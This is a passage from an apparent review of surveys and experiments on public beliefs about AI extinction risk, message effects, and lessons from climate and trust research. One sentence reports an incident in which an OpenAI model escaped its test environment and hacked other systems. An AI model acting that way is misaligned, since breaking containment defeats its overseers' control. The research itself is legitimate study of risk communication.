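| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% | 2% |

The belief that AI will be under control looks most like false reassurance, but only about 30 people expressed it. Most of them thought that AI must obey people because people program it. A smaller number expected regulation or careful handling to keep it safe. In the comments that Rethink Priorities published under this theme, nobody credits researchers or campaigners who work on AI risk.

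One participant did point to a result of safety work, arguing that companies can clearly control what their AI does because most AI projects have managed to filter out illegal or sexual content. Guest and colleagues worried that people would make this inference, taking a chatbot's polite behaviour as a sign that researchers have solved the problem. A single comment shows that people do make it, but not how often.

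"Not yet" was a more common reason. Several participants thought AI might become dangerous in a few years or decades and concluded that it did not need attention now. That conclusion follows only if somebody notices the danger in time and deals with it. Rethink Priorities suggests that many of these people may believe somebody will, without saying so. They may equally not have thought about who would do it.

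The answers of people who had other priorities are harder to interpret. Many objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, and others thought climate change was more urgent. Among participants who disagreed, 43% of younger ones cited other priorities, compared with 28% of older ones. People who gave this reason might still support efforts to reduce the risk, since someone can think a problem is less important than nuclear war and also think that nobody has it under control.

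Rethink Priorities did not weight the sample to match the population, and it warns that people may invent reasons for an opinion after the fact. It also did not analyse comments from people who agreed with the statement, so the table may miss people who think preventing extinction should be a global priority but are reassured because they believe the right people are already dealing with it.

### Reassured, or without an opinion?

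The belief that AI is controllable by nature seems to be much more common than those 30 comments suggest. When Eom and colleagues asked people directly, 41.5% agreed that generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33% disagreed. People agree with a statement more readily than they think of it for themselves, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The statement is also vague, and someone who agrees may mean only that a chatbot waits for a prompt.

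Whatever they meant, their reassurance is about machines and has little to do with AI safety organisations. Someone who thinks computers can only follow orders would have no reason to feel safer on hearing that a research institute has received a large grant, and might well wonder why the institute is needed.

The Future of Life Institute's survey came closest to asking whether the work is on track, by asking for a forecast. About half of respondents expected companies to develop advanced AI "quickly with minimal safeguards". For expert-level AI, which matches skilled people across many tasks, 75% expected somebody to build it and only 15% expected something to prevent it. People who expect minimal safeguards are unlikely to think that the organisations promoting safeguards are succeeding. They might still expect no catastrophe, because they think AI is harmless or expect to be lucky.

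Among people who knew least about AI's abilities, 26% expected something to prevent expert-level AI, compared with 8% of those who knew most. Some of the 26% may assume that someone will step in, but the survey did not ask who.

Respondents to Fathom's survey saw the obstacles to better safeguards as largely political rather than technical. They may be right about many safeguards, such as age checks for chatbots, but this view would be too optimistic about alignment, which scientists have not solved. Pew found low trust in government, but people who distrust politicians could still be falsely reassured by assuming that scientists already know what to do.

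Most people probably have no opinion on whether AI safety organisations will succeed. Many Americans do not think of AI when they think of extinction, and "don't know" and "none of the above" are popular answers even when pollsters supply the options. Of those who do have an opinion, more seem to doubt the people in charge than to trust them. Aschenbrenner described a false reassurance that comes from seeing many capable people at work. This requires some familiarity with the field, so it may be more common among donors and interested followers than among the general public, but none of these surveys separates these groups.

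Someone who had no expectations of an organisation cannot lose faith in its progress after a setback, such as a change of course. News of the setback may be the first thing that person hears about the organisation.

### A question that would measure the belief

A survey can create the opinion it is meant to record. If an interviewer describes an organisation and then asks whether it will succeed, many people will form an answer on the spot, and they may give a different one the next day. Surveys taken at one moment also can't show what caused an opinion, which requires experiments. Respondents can explain their opinions, but the survey gives researchers no way to check those explanations.

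A better survey would let people say that they have no opinion, and would keep apart the beliefs that someone is working on the problem, that the work is advancing and that it is on track. It might ask:

1. Have you heard of any organisations that work to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe? If so, please name one.
2. Some experts believe that future AI systems could kill a large part of humanity. Others believe that this is very unlikely. Which of these comes closest to your own view?
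   - There is no serious danger of this kind.
   - People are working to prevent it and will probably succeed in time.
   - People are making progress on preventing it, but probably will not succeed in time.
   - People are working to prevent it, but are making little or no progress.
   - Hardly anyone is working to prevent it.
   - I have no opinion about this.
3. What is the main reason for your answer?

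Asking for a name would catch people who claim to recognise organisations they have never heard of. The open question at the end is needed to identify false reassurance. Someone who expects success because "the experts are working on it" would count as falsely reassured, but someone who mentions a particular research result would not. Interviewers should ask these questions before any others about AI, so that descriptions of its benefits or dangers do not influence the answers.

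The second question mentions experts who fear a catastrophe, which may worry people who had never considered one. Pollsters could test this by leaving the first two sentences out for a random half of the sample. They would also need a large sample. If only 3% of people were falsely reassured, a survey of 1,000 would find about 30 of them, too few to compare young with old or donors with everyone else.

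## Experiments with messages about AI risk

An experiment can show how a message affects people's opinions if researchers randomly assign who receives it. Messages about AI risk can differ in the danger they describe, who delivers them, and how close to being solved they make the problem seem, but researchers have mostly varied the danger.

### Headlines about extinction

Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms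 or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

People who read about existential risk rated AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise of 0.31 points was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing many hypotheses.

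Reading about existential risk did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms too. In the second, they thought these harms would matter less if they happened, but the difference of 0.42 points out of ten narrowly missed significance after correction. The third experiment, the largest, did not reproduce this difference. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

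This is good evidence that worrying about one danger does not stop people worrying about another. But participants could rate both highly without having to choose between them, whereas a newspaper has limited space and a foundation has limited money. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open whether existential risk displaces other harms in funding or regulation. The experiments also provide little evidence about AI safety organisations. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including support for AI policies, but not whether people expected anyone to prevent the dangers.

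### An evening at Harvard

A much weaker study produced a more striking result. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience themselves and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

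Attendees twice estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, each time choosing one of seven ranges. Most of the 89 (54) chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using midpoints, but this exaggerates the change because a median can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle change their answers.

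| How much they had heard about the risk before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 60% of newcomers who moved up were nine people, and the 20% of experts who moved down were two, so the difference could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The experts were also self-described. Attendees rated their earlier knowledge after the event, so people who had just learned a lot may have decided that they had known little before. This could produce part of the pattern in the table.

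Because people chose to attend, the results may not apply to anyone else. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction, compared with 70% in the national poll of 2023. A typical audience might have changed its views less, or it might have changed them more because fewer people would have agreed at the start. Half of those present did not complete both surveys, and that half would include anyone who walked out unconvinced.

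Without a control group, it is also impossible to tell how much of the change came from Soares's arguments. People may have raised their estimates because they had spent an hour thinking about AI, or because they felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the social pressure but do not list the missing control group as a limitation. They calculate a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of an upward shift. This makes it very unlikely that the 29 moves up and 6 moves down were a coincidence, but it does not show what caused them. A simple improvement would have been to randomly assign half the audience to spend the hour on another subject before answering the second survey.

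The question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who expected governments to intervene in time could have answered 95% and still expected humanity to be fine. The estimates therefore don't show whether the audience thought AI safety organisations would succeed, even though the speaker runs one.

Field surveyed AI researchers and engineers, randomly assigning each to read one of four short texts. They rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. Three of the texts were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk. None of the texts changed opinions significantly. Field suspects that experts hold settled views of AI that a short reading cannot shift. But only 87 people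 got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so he could have detected only a large effect.

### Does fear of extinction make people act?

Campaigners usually want people to act, which takes more than convincing them that the danger is greater. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction are a poor way to get people to act. They think that politicians will regulate AI properly only under public pressure, and that three years of prominent warnings have created little of it. They offer three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth (so rapid progress in AI sounds far-fetched), and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

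They also point to Google searches. Few people searched for "AI extinction" even after the Center for AI Safety's statement, but searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025, when the news covered the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine after conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time.

In October 2025, a study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs came first, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk did a little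 better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth out of six.

This method only compares messages with one another, so it doesn't show how many people any message would persuade. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group that saw no messages, and they did not measure opinions beforehand or check whether anyone later signed a petition. Hoes and Gilardi did have a control group and found that reading about existential risk had some effect on beliefs, although they were measuring something different.

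Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, was very unpopular. Without it, the theme's average rises to zero, the middle of the scale. A badly written message about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in the same way. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, though they should have failed too if people were recoiling from the thought of death.

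Even jobs, the winning theme, may not lead people to act. Focus group participants cared a great deal about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility, and they rarely saw the issue as political. Trippenbach and colleagues also admit they have no direct evidence that their psychological explanations apply to AI.

More recent focus groups suggest that a real event can make a catastrophe easier to talk about. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. The most effective argument for safety rules started with present problems, including jobs and harm to children. It then described an incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others, before turning to future catastrophes. This supports the advice to start with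 everyday concerns, but not the idea that the public can't engage with catastrophe. But focus groups are small, and these had no control group either.

Starting with everyday harms could also mislead people about progress. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to independent audits and safety tests, which would also help with catastrophic risks. They warn that it might instead lead to parental controls that "pacify public concern" and do little else. The campaign could then falsely reassure its own supporters, who might well see such a law as a victory for AI safety and stop worrying.

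### Does it matter who is speaking?

People surveyed by the Future of Life Institute had relatively high trust in researchers at universities and non-profits for guidance on AI safety, but this doesn't show that a warning is more convincing when it comes from them. To test that, researchers have to show different people the same message and vary the source it is attributed to.

Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, published raw data from an experiment with 635 adults in China in April 2026. The experiment varied whether the information came from scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI, and whether the risk was visible or invisible. Each of the twelve versions had only about 53 participants. Participants rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI, and they rated their trust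 in AI and in science both before and after. The data could show whether people in China find scientists more credible than AI companies on this subject, but not how people respond to a non-profit, because the experiment didn't include one as a source.

The speaker might matter even more when the news is good, because a company obviously has more reason than a university researcher to say that the company's safety research is going well. None of these experiments compared reassurance from different speakers.

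### How well is the work going?

None of them varied how well the work on catastrophic risk is going, either.

| Study | What varied | Did it vary the danger, the speaker or the state of the solution? |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines about catastrophe, immediate harms or benefits, or no headlines | The danger |
| Kestin and Soares | Nothing, since everyone attended the same event | None of them |
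| Field | Which of four texts people read | Mainly the danger, though authors also differed |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | The theme and wording of the messages people compared | The danger |
| Zhang | The source, and whether the risk was visible | The speaker and the danger |

Field unintentionally came close to testing the effect of presenting a solution. The *WIRED* article he used as a neutral comparison had the headline "A New Trick Could Block the Malicious Use of AI", so one group read about a possible solution while the others read warnings. The groups reacted similarly, but they were small, and the texts differed in too many other ways to isolate the solution's effect.

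Two studies on other questions suggest that hearing about safeguards can matter. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the public imagined working at a company whose AI had feelings. They read that the project had safeguards, that it had none, or nothing about safeguards, and then rated their support for it. Support differed significantly between the three versions, which accounted for about 12% of the variation in the answers. But AI with feelings is a different problem from AI catastrophe, and a project can have safeguards that are not good enough.

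In *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, 57% of voters wanted to ban a local data centre if the alternative was to build it with no special rules for AI. This fell to 38% when the alternative included mandatory safeguards. However, voters were choosing between policies, and had not heard that anyone had made AI safer.

The missing experiment would be easy to run. Everyone would read the same short text, explaining that some experts believe future AI systems could escape human control and kill a large part of humanity, and that several organisations are trying to prevent this. The researchers would then assign people at random to one of four endings:

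- **On track:** "An expert who has studied their work thinks they will probably solve the problem in time."
- **Making progress:** "An expert who has studied their work thinks they are making progress."
- **Not on track:** "An expert who has studied their work thinks they will probably not solve the problem in time."
- **No ending:** the text stops after mentioning the organisations.

Participants would then say how worried they are, how competent, honest and well-meaning they think the organisations are, and whether they support a particular regulation, such as compulsory independent testing of new AI systems. They would also estimate the chance that the problem will be solved in time. Experts disagree about that chance, so the researchers could find real people who hold each view, and tell every participant about the disagreement at the end.

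The "making progress" group would be the most interesting. If its estimates are close to those of the "on track" group, people are inferring a promise of success that the statement doesn't contain, and even accurate claims of progress could cause false reassurance. The group shown no ending would reveal what people assume when they know only that someone is working on the problem.

The effect on support for regulation is hard to predict. People who think the problem is nearly solved may see less need for a law, but people who think it is hopeless may not see the point of one. The effect could also depend on the speaker. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a 2023 survey, Americans who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions on AI, while those who trusted the government were more inclined. These are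 only correlations, but they suggest that good news might weaken support for regulation more if it makes people trust companies than if it makes them trust a government institute. Researchers could test this by attributing each ending to a company, a non-profit, an academic or an official.

With about 1,000 people in each group, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support for regulation from 70% to 64%. Testing the four endings would take about 4,000 people, far fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Testing each ending with each of four speakers would take about 16,000.

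Two weeks later, the researchers could tell half of each group that the organisations had abandoned their main approach, then ask everyone the same questions again. If people react like Ben in the invented example, those who had read that the work was on track should lose the most confidence. A separate question about honesty would show whether they also felt deceived.

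## Experiments from other sciences: good news, admitted doubt and broken promises

Researchers in other fields have run experiments similar to those missing from AI safety. Some told people that the world was making progress on climate change, then asked whether they still wanted to help address it. Others stated the uncertainty in an official statistic and measured whether readers trusted it less. Still others asked voters what they thought of a president who had made a threat but not carried it out. AI safety organisations face similar choices when they announce a result, admit they are unsure of it, or abandon a plan.

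### Good news about the climate

News of progress could make people try harder or stop trying. Chiancone, Chugh and colleagues (2024), in *Good news about good news?*, explain why with a simple model. Someone is deciding whether to contribute to a shared project, such as cutting carbon emissions. B is what success would be worth to that person, c is what contributing would cost, and δ is how much the contribution would raise the probability of success. It makes sense to contribute if

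δB > c

Suppose success is worth $1 million to someone who is thinking of giving $100. The gift makes sense only if it raises the chance of success by more than one in 10,000. A person who thinks the project is doomed will estimate that increase, δ, at zero and keep the money. Good news may convince this person that the project has a chance. But someone who already gives may conclude from the same news that the project will succeed anyway, and so also estimate δ at zero.

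One person's contribution to something as large as a country's climate policy makes almost no difference to its success, whether the news is good or bad. Chiancone and colleagues therefore also consider other motives. Some people like to join in when many others are contributing, and contrarians may do the opposite.

*A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) provides the best-known evidence that good news reduces effort. In its main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about global carbon emissions. Emissions had not grown in 2014. The optimistic message presented this as the first such year in four decades, while the pessimistic one said that emissions had once again failed to fall. Readers of the optimistic message felt less distressed, less at risk and less motivated to act than readers of the pessimistic one. The optimistic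 message also did not make people feel more able to do something about the problem, although that was the main argument for using it.

Hornsey and Fielding describe the optimistic message as less successful at increasing motivation than the pessimistic one. The bad news may have raised motivation while the good news did little, so this comparison doesn't show that good news is worse than no news. An organisation with a good result usually has to choose between announcing it and saying nothing, so it would learn more from the comparison with the neutral message.

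Another objection from Chiancone and colleagues is that participants who read a message about emissions and then answer questions about it can easily guess what the researchers are looking for. Hornsey and Fielding also asked people how the message had affected them, and people are poor judges of this.

The researchers hid the purpose of their own preregistered experiment better. In May 2023, 2,001 Americans took a ten-question quiz about climate change. Three of the answers were good news: US emissions had fallen by about 15% since 2007, the cost of building large solar plants by about 80% in ten years, and wind and solar power employed four times as many Americans as coal. Most participants had been too pessimistic, including 92% on the cost of solar power. The researchers then told each person the correct answers to a random selection of these three questions, ranging from none to all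 three. Afterwards they asked about worry, taxes and climate policy, and how much of a possible $100 lottery prize the person would give to a climate campaign group.

The good news had no significant average effect on any of the six outcomes. Even for the clearest difference, chance alone would produce one at least as large about a third of the time. Among the most pessimistic third of participants, each piece of good news reduced donations by about $3.42, but this result was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The model would also predict the opposite effect for people who had thought the project was doomed.

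But the good news didn't make people more optimistic either. Participants who learned that solar power had become much cheaper were no more likely than others to expect the world to halve its emissions by 2050. Chiancone and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment therefore can't show what happens when people come to believe that a problem is being solved. It does show that people can accept three encouraging facts without changing their forecast. They may be better at telling the difference between making progress and being on track than the idea of false reassurance suggests, or they may just have fixed opinions about the climate.

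*Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) combined 46 studies of hope and willingness to act on climate change. It reported effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Messages meant to raise hope increased engagement by 0.08, so if half of the people who saw no such message were above a certain level of engagement, about 53% of those who saw one would be. Messages suggesting that society could solve the problem had an effect of 0.05, which was not statistically significant.

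The largest effect, 0.49, came from two studies of longer activities, one of which had people play a climate simulation. Neither had a control group, so it would be unwise to conclude that a long programme works better than a short text. The lack of a control group was also the main flaw in the study of Soares's talk at Harvard.

Why people were hopeful mattered more than how hopeful they were. Those who were hopeful because they thought they could do something about climate change were more engaged (a correlation of 0.40), while those who were hopeful because they thought it wasn't a problem were less engaged (−0.40). These are only correlations, and people who doubt that a problem exists are unlikely to work on it, whether or not they are hopeful. False reassurance falls between these two kinds of hope, because a falsely reassured person accepts that the problem is real but leaves it to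 others.

Most messages about climate change seem to have small effects. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested ten widely cited approaches on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by one to four percentage points, and none increased donations. If messages about progress on AI have effects of this size, an experiment with a few hundred people would miss them.

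### A technical solution that might weaken support for restraint

Solar geoengineering may be a closer parallel to AI safety research than falling emissions are. It would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight into space, without removing the cause of the warming. *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that opponents of the research warn that the prospect of this solution would distract the public and politicians from cutting emissions. The term "moral hazard" comes from insurance, where people may take more risks because they are covered. Somebody who hears that researchers are learning to align AI systems might likewise see less need to slow AI development.

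Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, tested climate messages on about 340,000 Facebook users. They measured what people did, which is harder to distort than what people say they would do. Messages that mentioned solar geoengineering, or technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air, made people neither more nor less likely to support a large American environmental charity than ordinary climate messages did. The exceptions were messages with extreme wording or from extreme speakers.

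*Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions Reductions* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar conclusion from an experiment registered in advance. It also considers the opposite possibility, that geoengineering might act as a "clarion call", because a person who learns that scientists are thinking of dimming the sun may decide that climate change is worse than they had thought. An average effect near zero could therefore hide some people becoming complacent and others becoming alarmed.

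Both experiments used balanced information, but an organisation announcing its own result has a reason to leave out the drawbacks. Merk and Wagner's exceptions suggest that leaving them out could matter. Neither experiment covered politicians, whose complacency would do more damage than an average Facebook user's.

AI safety announcements could have larger effects than these climate messages, because few people have settled views on whether researchers will make AI safe. Chiancone and colleagues describe American opinion on climate change as stable and highly politicised, which may be why the facts they presented had so little effect.

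Alignment also lacks an agreed unit of measurement, such as the tonne for emissions, so outsiders have to rely on someone else's description of its progress. That description may come from a company that sells AI, whereas the participants in these experiments had less reason to suspect a commercial motive.

The model fits donors to AI safety better than it fits the general public. The field is small enough for a large gift to make a noticeable difference, so news that an institute is well funded and making progress may lead a donor to give elsewhere. If the news is accurate, that may be the right decision. But there is little evidence on committed supporters even for climate change, since only one of the studies Geiger and colleagues included was of activists.

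### Doubt in numbers and in words

Scientists often worry that if they admit uncertainty, the public will think them incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and then in one on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). They studied uncertainty about past and present facts that could in principle be known, such as how many people are unemployed.

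In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, the number of tigers in India, or global warming since 1880. One group read only one figure, for example that an estimated 1,484,000 people were unemployed. A second group also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was "some uncertainty" about the estimate and that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

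The range did not significantly reduce trust in the figure, but the statement in words reduced it from 4.52 to 3.51. The statement also reduced trust in the report's writers from 4.55 to 4.19, while the range left this almost unchanged at 4.58. The results for tigers and global warming were much the same as for unemployment.

Van der Bles and colleagues then pooled the four experiments. The table shows the effects as Cohen's d, relative to texts that expressed no uncertainty.

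| How the text expressed uncertainty | Effect on trust in the number | Effect on trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A statement in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

One explanation is that a precise range shows that the experts know how uncertain the figure is. But the two texts also gave readers different information. Readers who saw the range learned that the unemployment figure could be wrong by about 5%. "Somewhat higher or lower" gave little idea of the size of the possible error, so readers of that text had good reason to trust the number less.

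In the second experiment, doubling the width of the range did not significantly reduce trust in either the number or its source, perhaps because people did not know how wide a range for unemployment should be. Readers often missed very short hedges. Those who saw the word "estimated" before a figure thought it just as certain as those who saw the figure alone.

The fourth experiment used a more divisive subject, immigration from the European Union. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures and the officials less from the start, but they reacted no worse to the uncertainty than people who viewed immigration favourably.

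In the test on the BBC's website in October 2019, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on the job market. Some had read that unemployment was 3.9%, some that it was "an estimated 3.9%", and some that it was an estimated 3.9%, with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers who saw the range noticed the uncertainty, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. The readers were volunteers who already thought well of the statisticians, rating their trustworthiness 5.28 out of 7 on average, so they may have been unusually forgiving.

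A larger and newer experiment had a similar result. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) gave 10,519 people statistics about COVID-19 with or without a range. The range may have made the numbers seem slightly less trustworthy, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

Averages can hide disagreement between individuals. An earlier review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes American studies from the 1990s in which people read about ranges of estimates for environmental health risks. Across these studies, 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. An organisation that publishes a range may therefore gain trust with some readers and lose it with others.

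Some of the numbers that AI safety organisations publish resemble unemployment figures, because the uncertainty is about something that already exists. METR, for example, estimates how long a task an existing AI system can complete. These experiments suggest that METR would lose little trust by stating a range. They provide much less support for the claim that a research institute would lose no trust by saying its approach has a 10% to 60% chance of working. That is uncertainty about the future, which van der Bles and colleagues did not test, and earlier research found that people generally dislike such uncertainty when making decisions.

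Official statisticians also have a reputation that most AI safety organisations lack. Someone who has never heard of an institute may have only its announcement to judge it by, so any admission of doubt would be a large part of what they know about it. If a company says it can't be sure its new model is safe, some people may admire its honesty, but others may suspect it of advertising the model's power or preparing an excuse.

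### When a forecast turns out to be wrong

Hiding doubt can be tempting because the benefits come before any harm. *Media Representations of Science during the First Wave of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of Irish news and social media, summarises experiments by Kreps and Kriner on how people react to pandemic forecasts. Playing down the forecasts' uncertainty immediately increased trust in science and support for policies based on it, but put that trust at greater risk if the forecasts later proved wrong.

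An organisation that overstates its certainty will tend to produce more people like Ben in the invented example, whose confidence had further to fall after the reversal.

The Irish study found something similar outside the laboratory. When scientific advice on subjects such as face coverings changed, or scientists contradicted one another, people expressed frustration in the news and on social media. Many articles also explained that scientific knowledge is provisional and that scientists are supposed to revise it. According to the study, these articles softened the frustration, but it had no control group, so it can't show how people would have reacted without them.

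Admitting uncertainty is also different from admitting error. If an evaluator says that a system can complete tasks lasting between two and six hours, and better tests later show that the figure is five, the original estimate was still correct, whereas a single figure of three hours would have needed a correction. Ranges are therefore most useful to organisations that expect to revise their findings, which include nearly all of those in a field as young as AI safety.

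The later loss of trust depends on people finding out that the forecast was wrong. During the pandemic, they could compare forecasts with the number of deaths a few weeks later. An organisation that exaggerates how well alignment research is going may not face such a test for years, so it can keep the early benefit for much longer. Forecasts of what the next generation of AI models will be able to do are easier to check, so outsiders who want to know whether an organisation is overconfident could start with those.

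### Changing one's mind and breaking a promise

An organisation that reverses course may have changed its mind, broken a promise, or both. It changes its mind when it stops believing something, for instance that a line of research will work, and it breaks a promise when it fails to do something it led other people to rely on. The three cases below are invented.

| What the organisation does | Has it changed its mind? | Has it broken a promise? |
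|---|---|---|
| An institute drops a method it had called promising, because tests went badly | Yes | No |
| An institute drops the same method after telling donors that it would work on it for five years | Yes | Yes |
| A company releases a model before finishing the tests it had promised, although it still thinks the tests are necessary | No | Yes |

The institute in the first case has given outsiders a reason to think less of the method, but not of the institute's honesty. It might even deserve more trust, since it was willing to report a failure. The company in the last case has shown outsiders that it may break its promises when keeping them is expensive, but it has told them nothing new about whether the tests are useful.

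The second case is the most difficult. The institute's donors presumably want it to work on whatever is most likely to succeed, and keeping its promise would waste their money. But a promise isn't worth much if whoever made it can drop it whenever they have a better idea. The institute could ask its donors to release it from the promise or offer them refunds, but a company that has made a promise to the public has nobody to ask.

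Outsiders can easily confuse these cases. Organisations often announce plans in language that sounds like a promise ("we will focus on"), and a supporter may hear a commitment when staff meant only to describe their current thinking. An organisation that has broken a promise also has a reason to describe the change as learning from experience.

### Leaders who back down

Political scientists have studied broken commitments to explain why governments would believe each other's threats. Threats are easy to make, so a foreign government should ignore them unless backing down would harm the leader who made them. One possible harm is disapproval from the leader's own public, which researchers call an audience cost.

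In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) used experiments embedded in opinion surveys to test for audience costs, the public support leaders lose at home when they escalate a crisis and then back down. He presented the results as the first direct evidence that these costs exist. He found them in a wide range of situations, and they were larger when the leader had escalated further before backing down. An AI company that repeats a promise in speeches, policy documents and evidence to legislators might likewise lose more public support for breaking it than one that had mentioned it once.

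Some of this disapproval may have nothing to do with inconsistency. According to *Two Types of Audience Costs?*, a summary of an experiment on foreign policy crises, people penalise leaders both for being inconsistent and for threatening force in the first place. For example, 60% of voters might approve of a president who quietly stays out of a conflict, and 45% might approve of one who threatens to intervene and then backs down. If the threat alone would have lowered approval by 5 points, only 10 of the 15 points are a penalty for breaking one's word. Similarly, some of the people who are angry when an AI company withdraws a promise to slow down may never have liked the company.

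People may also care more about the policy than about the promise. In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2012) asks whether audiences for international agreements mind inconsistency or the policy itself. Somebody who thinks AI regulation is harmful would probably be pleased if a company dropped a promise to support it. A supporter of regulation would be unhappy, but might have been equally unhappy with a company that never made the promise. To find out how much people care about the promise, researchers have to compare reactions to two companies that now behave the same way, only one of which had promised to do otherwise.

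Trager and Vavreck raise a different objection in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*. Tomz shows that leaders lose support when they back down, but he does not compare this with the support they would lose by going to war. A leader who expects war to be more unpopular than backing down would still back down. Trager and Vavreck made the comparison with two large survey experiments that measured approval of the president after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

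An AI safety organisation should also weigh the harm of breaking a commitment against the harm of keeping it. Unlike a war, however, a bad research plan can continue for years without outsiders noticing, and nobody sees the better work that the staff could have done instead. The public may therefore punish an organisation for a sensible reversal but never for persisting with a mistake, which gives the organisation little reason to admit failure.

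### Why people dislike hypocrites

Breaking a promise can also look like hypocrisy, especially if the organisation has criticised others for the same behaviour. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) proposes that people dislike hypocrites because their criticism falsely signals that they behave well. The theory implies that hypocrites would escape the extra dislike if they corrected that false impression.

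The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes the five studies behind this claim. In the first, 619 people read four short stories about misconduct, such as a student cheating in a chemistry exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only when they didn't know how that character behaved. The second study found that condemning bad behaviour improved a character's reputation more than claiming not to engage in it. In the third, participants thought less of someone who illegally downloaded music while condemning the practice than of someone who downloaded it and denied doing so.

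The fourth study is the most relevant to organisations that might break their promises. It included "honest hypocrites", who condemned a kind of behaviour but admitted that they sometimes engaged in it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who behaved the same way but had never criticised anyone. In the fifth study, hypocrites admitted to a different but equally serious offence, which did not help them. Confessing seems to help only when it corrects the false impression created by condemning the behaviour.

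By this reasoning, an AI company that accuses its competitors of being reckless may gain a better reputation than one that only describes its own precautions, but it would also have more to lose if it turned out to be reckless in the same ways. It could protect itself by admitting its own lapses when it criticises others. The study does not show that an apology would work as well after journalists had discovered the lapses, because by then the company would already have benefited from the false impression.

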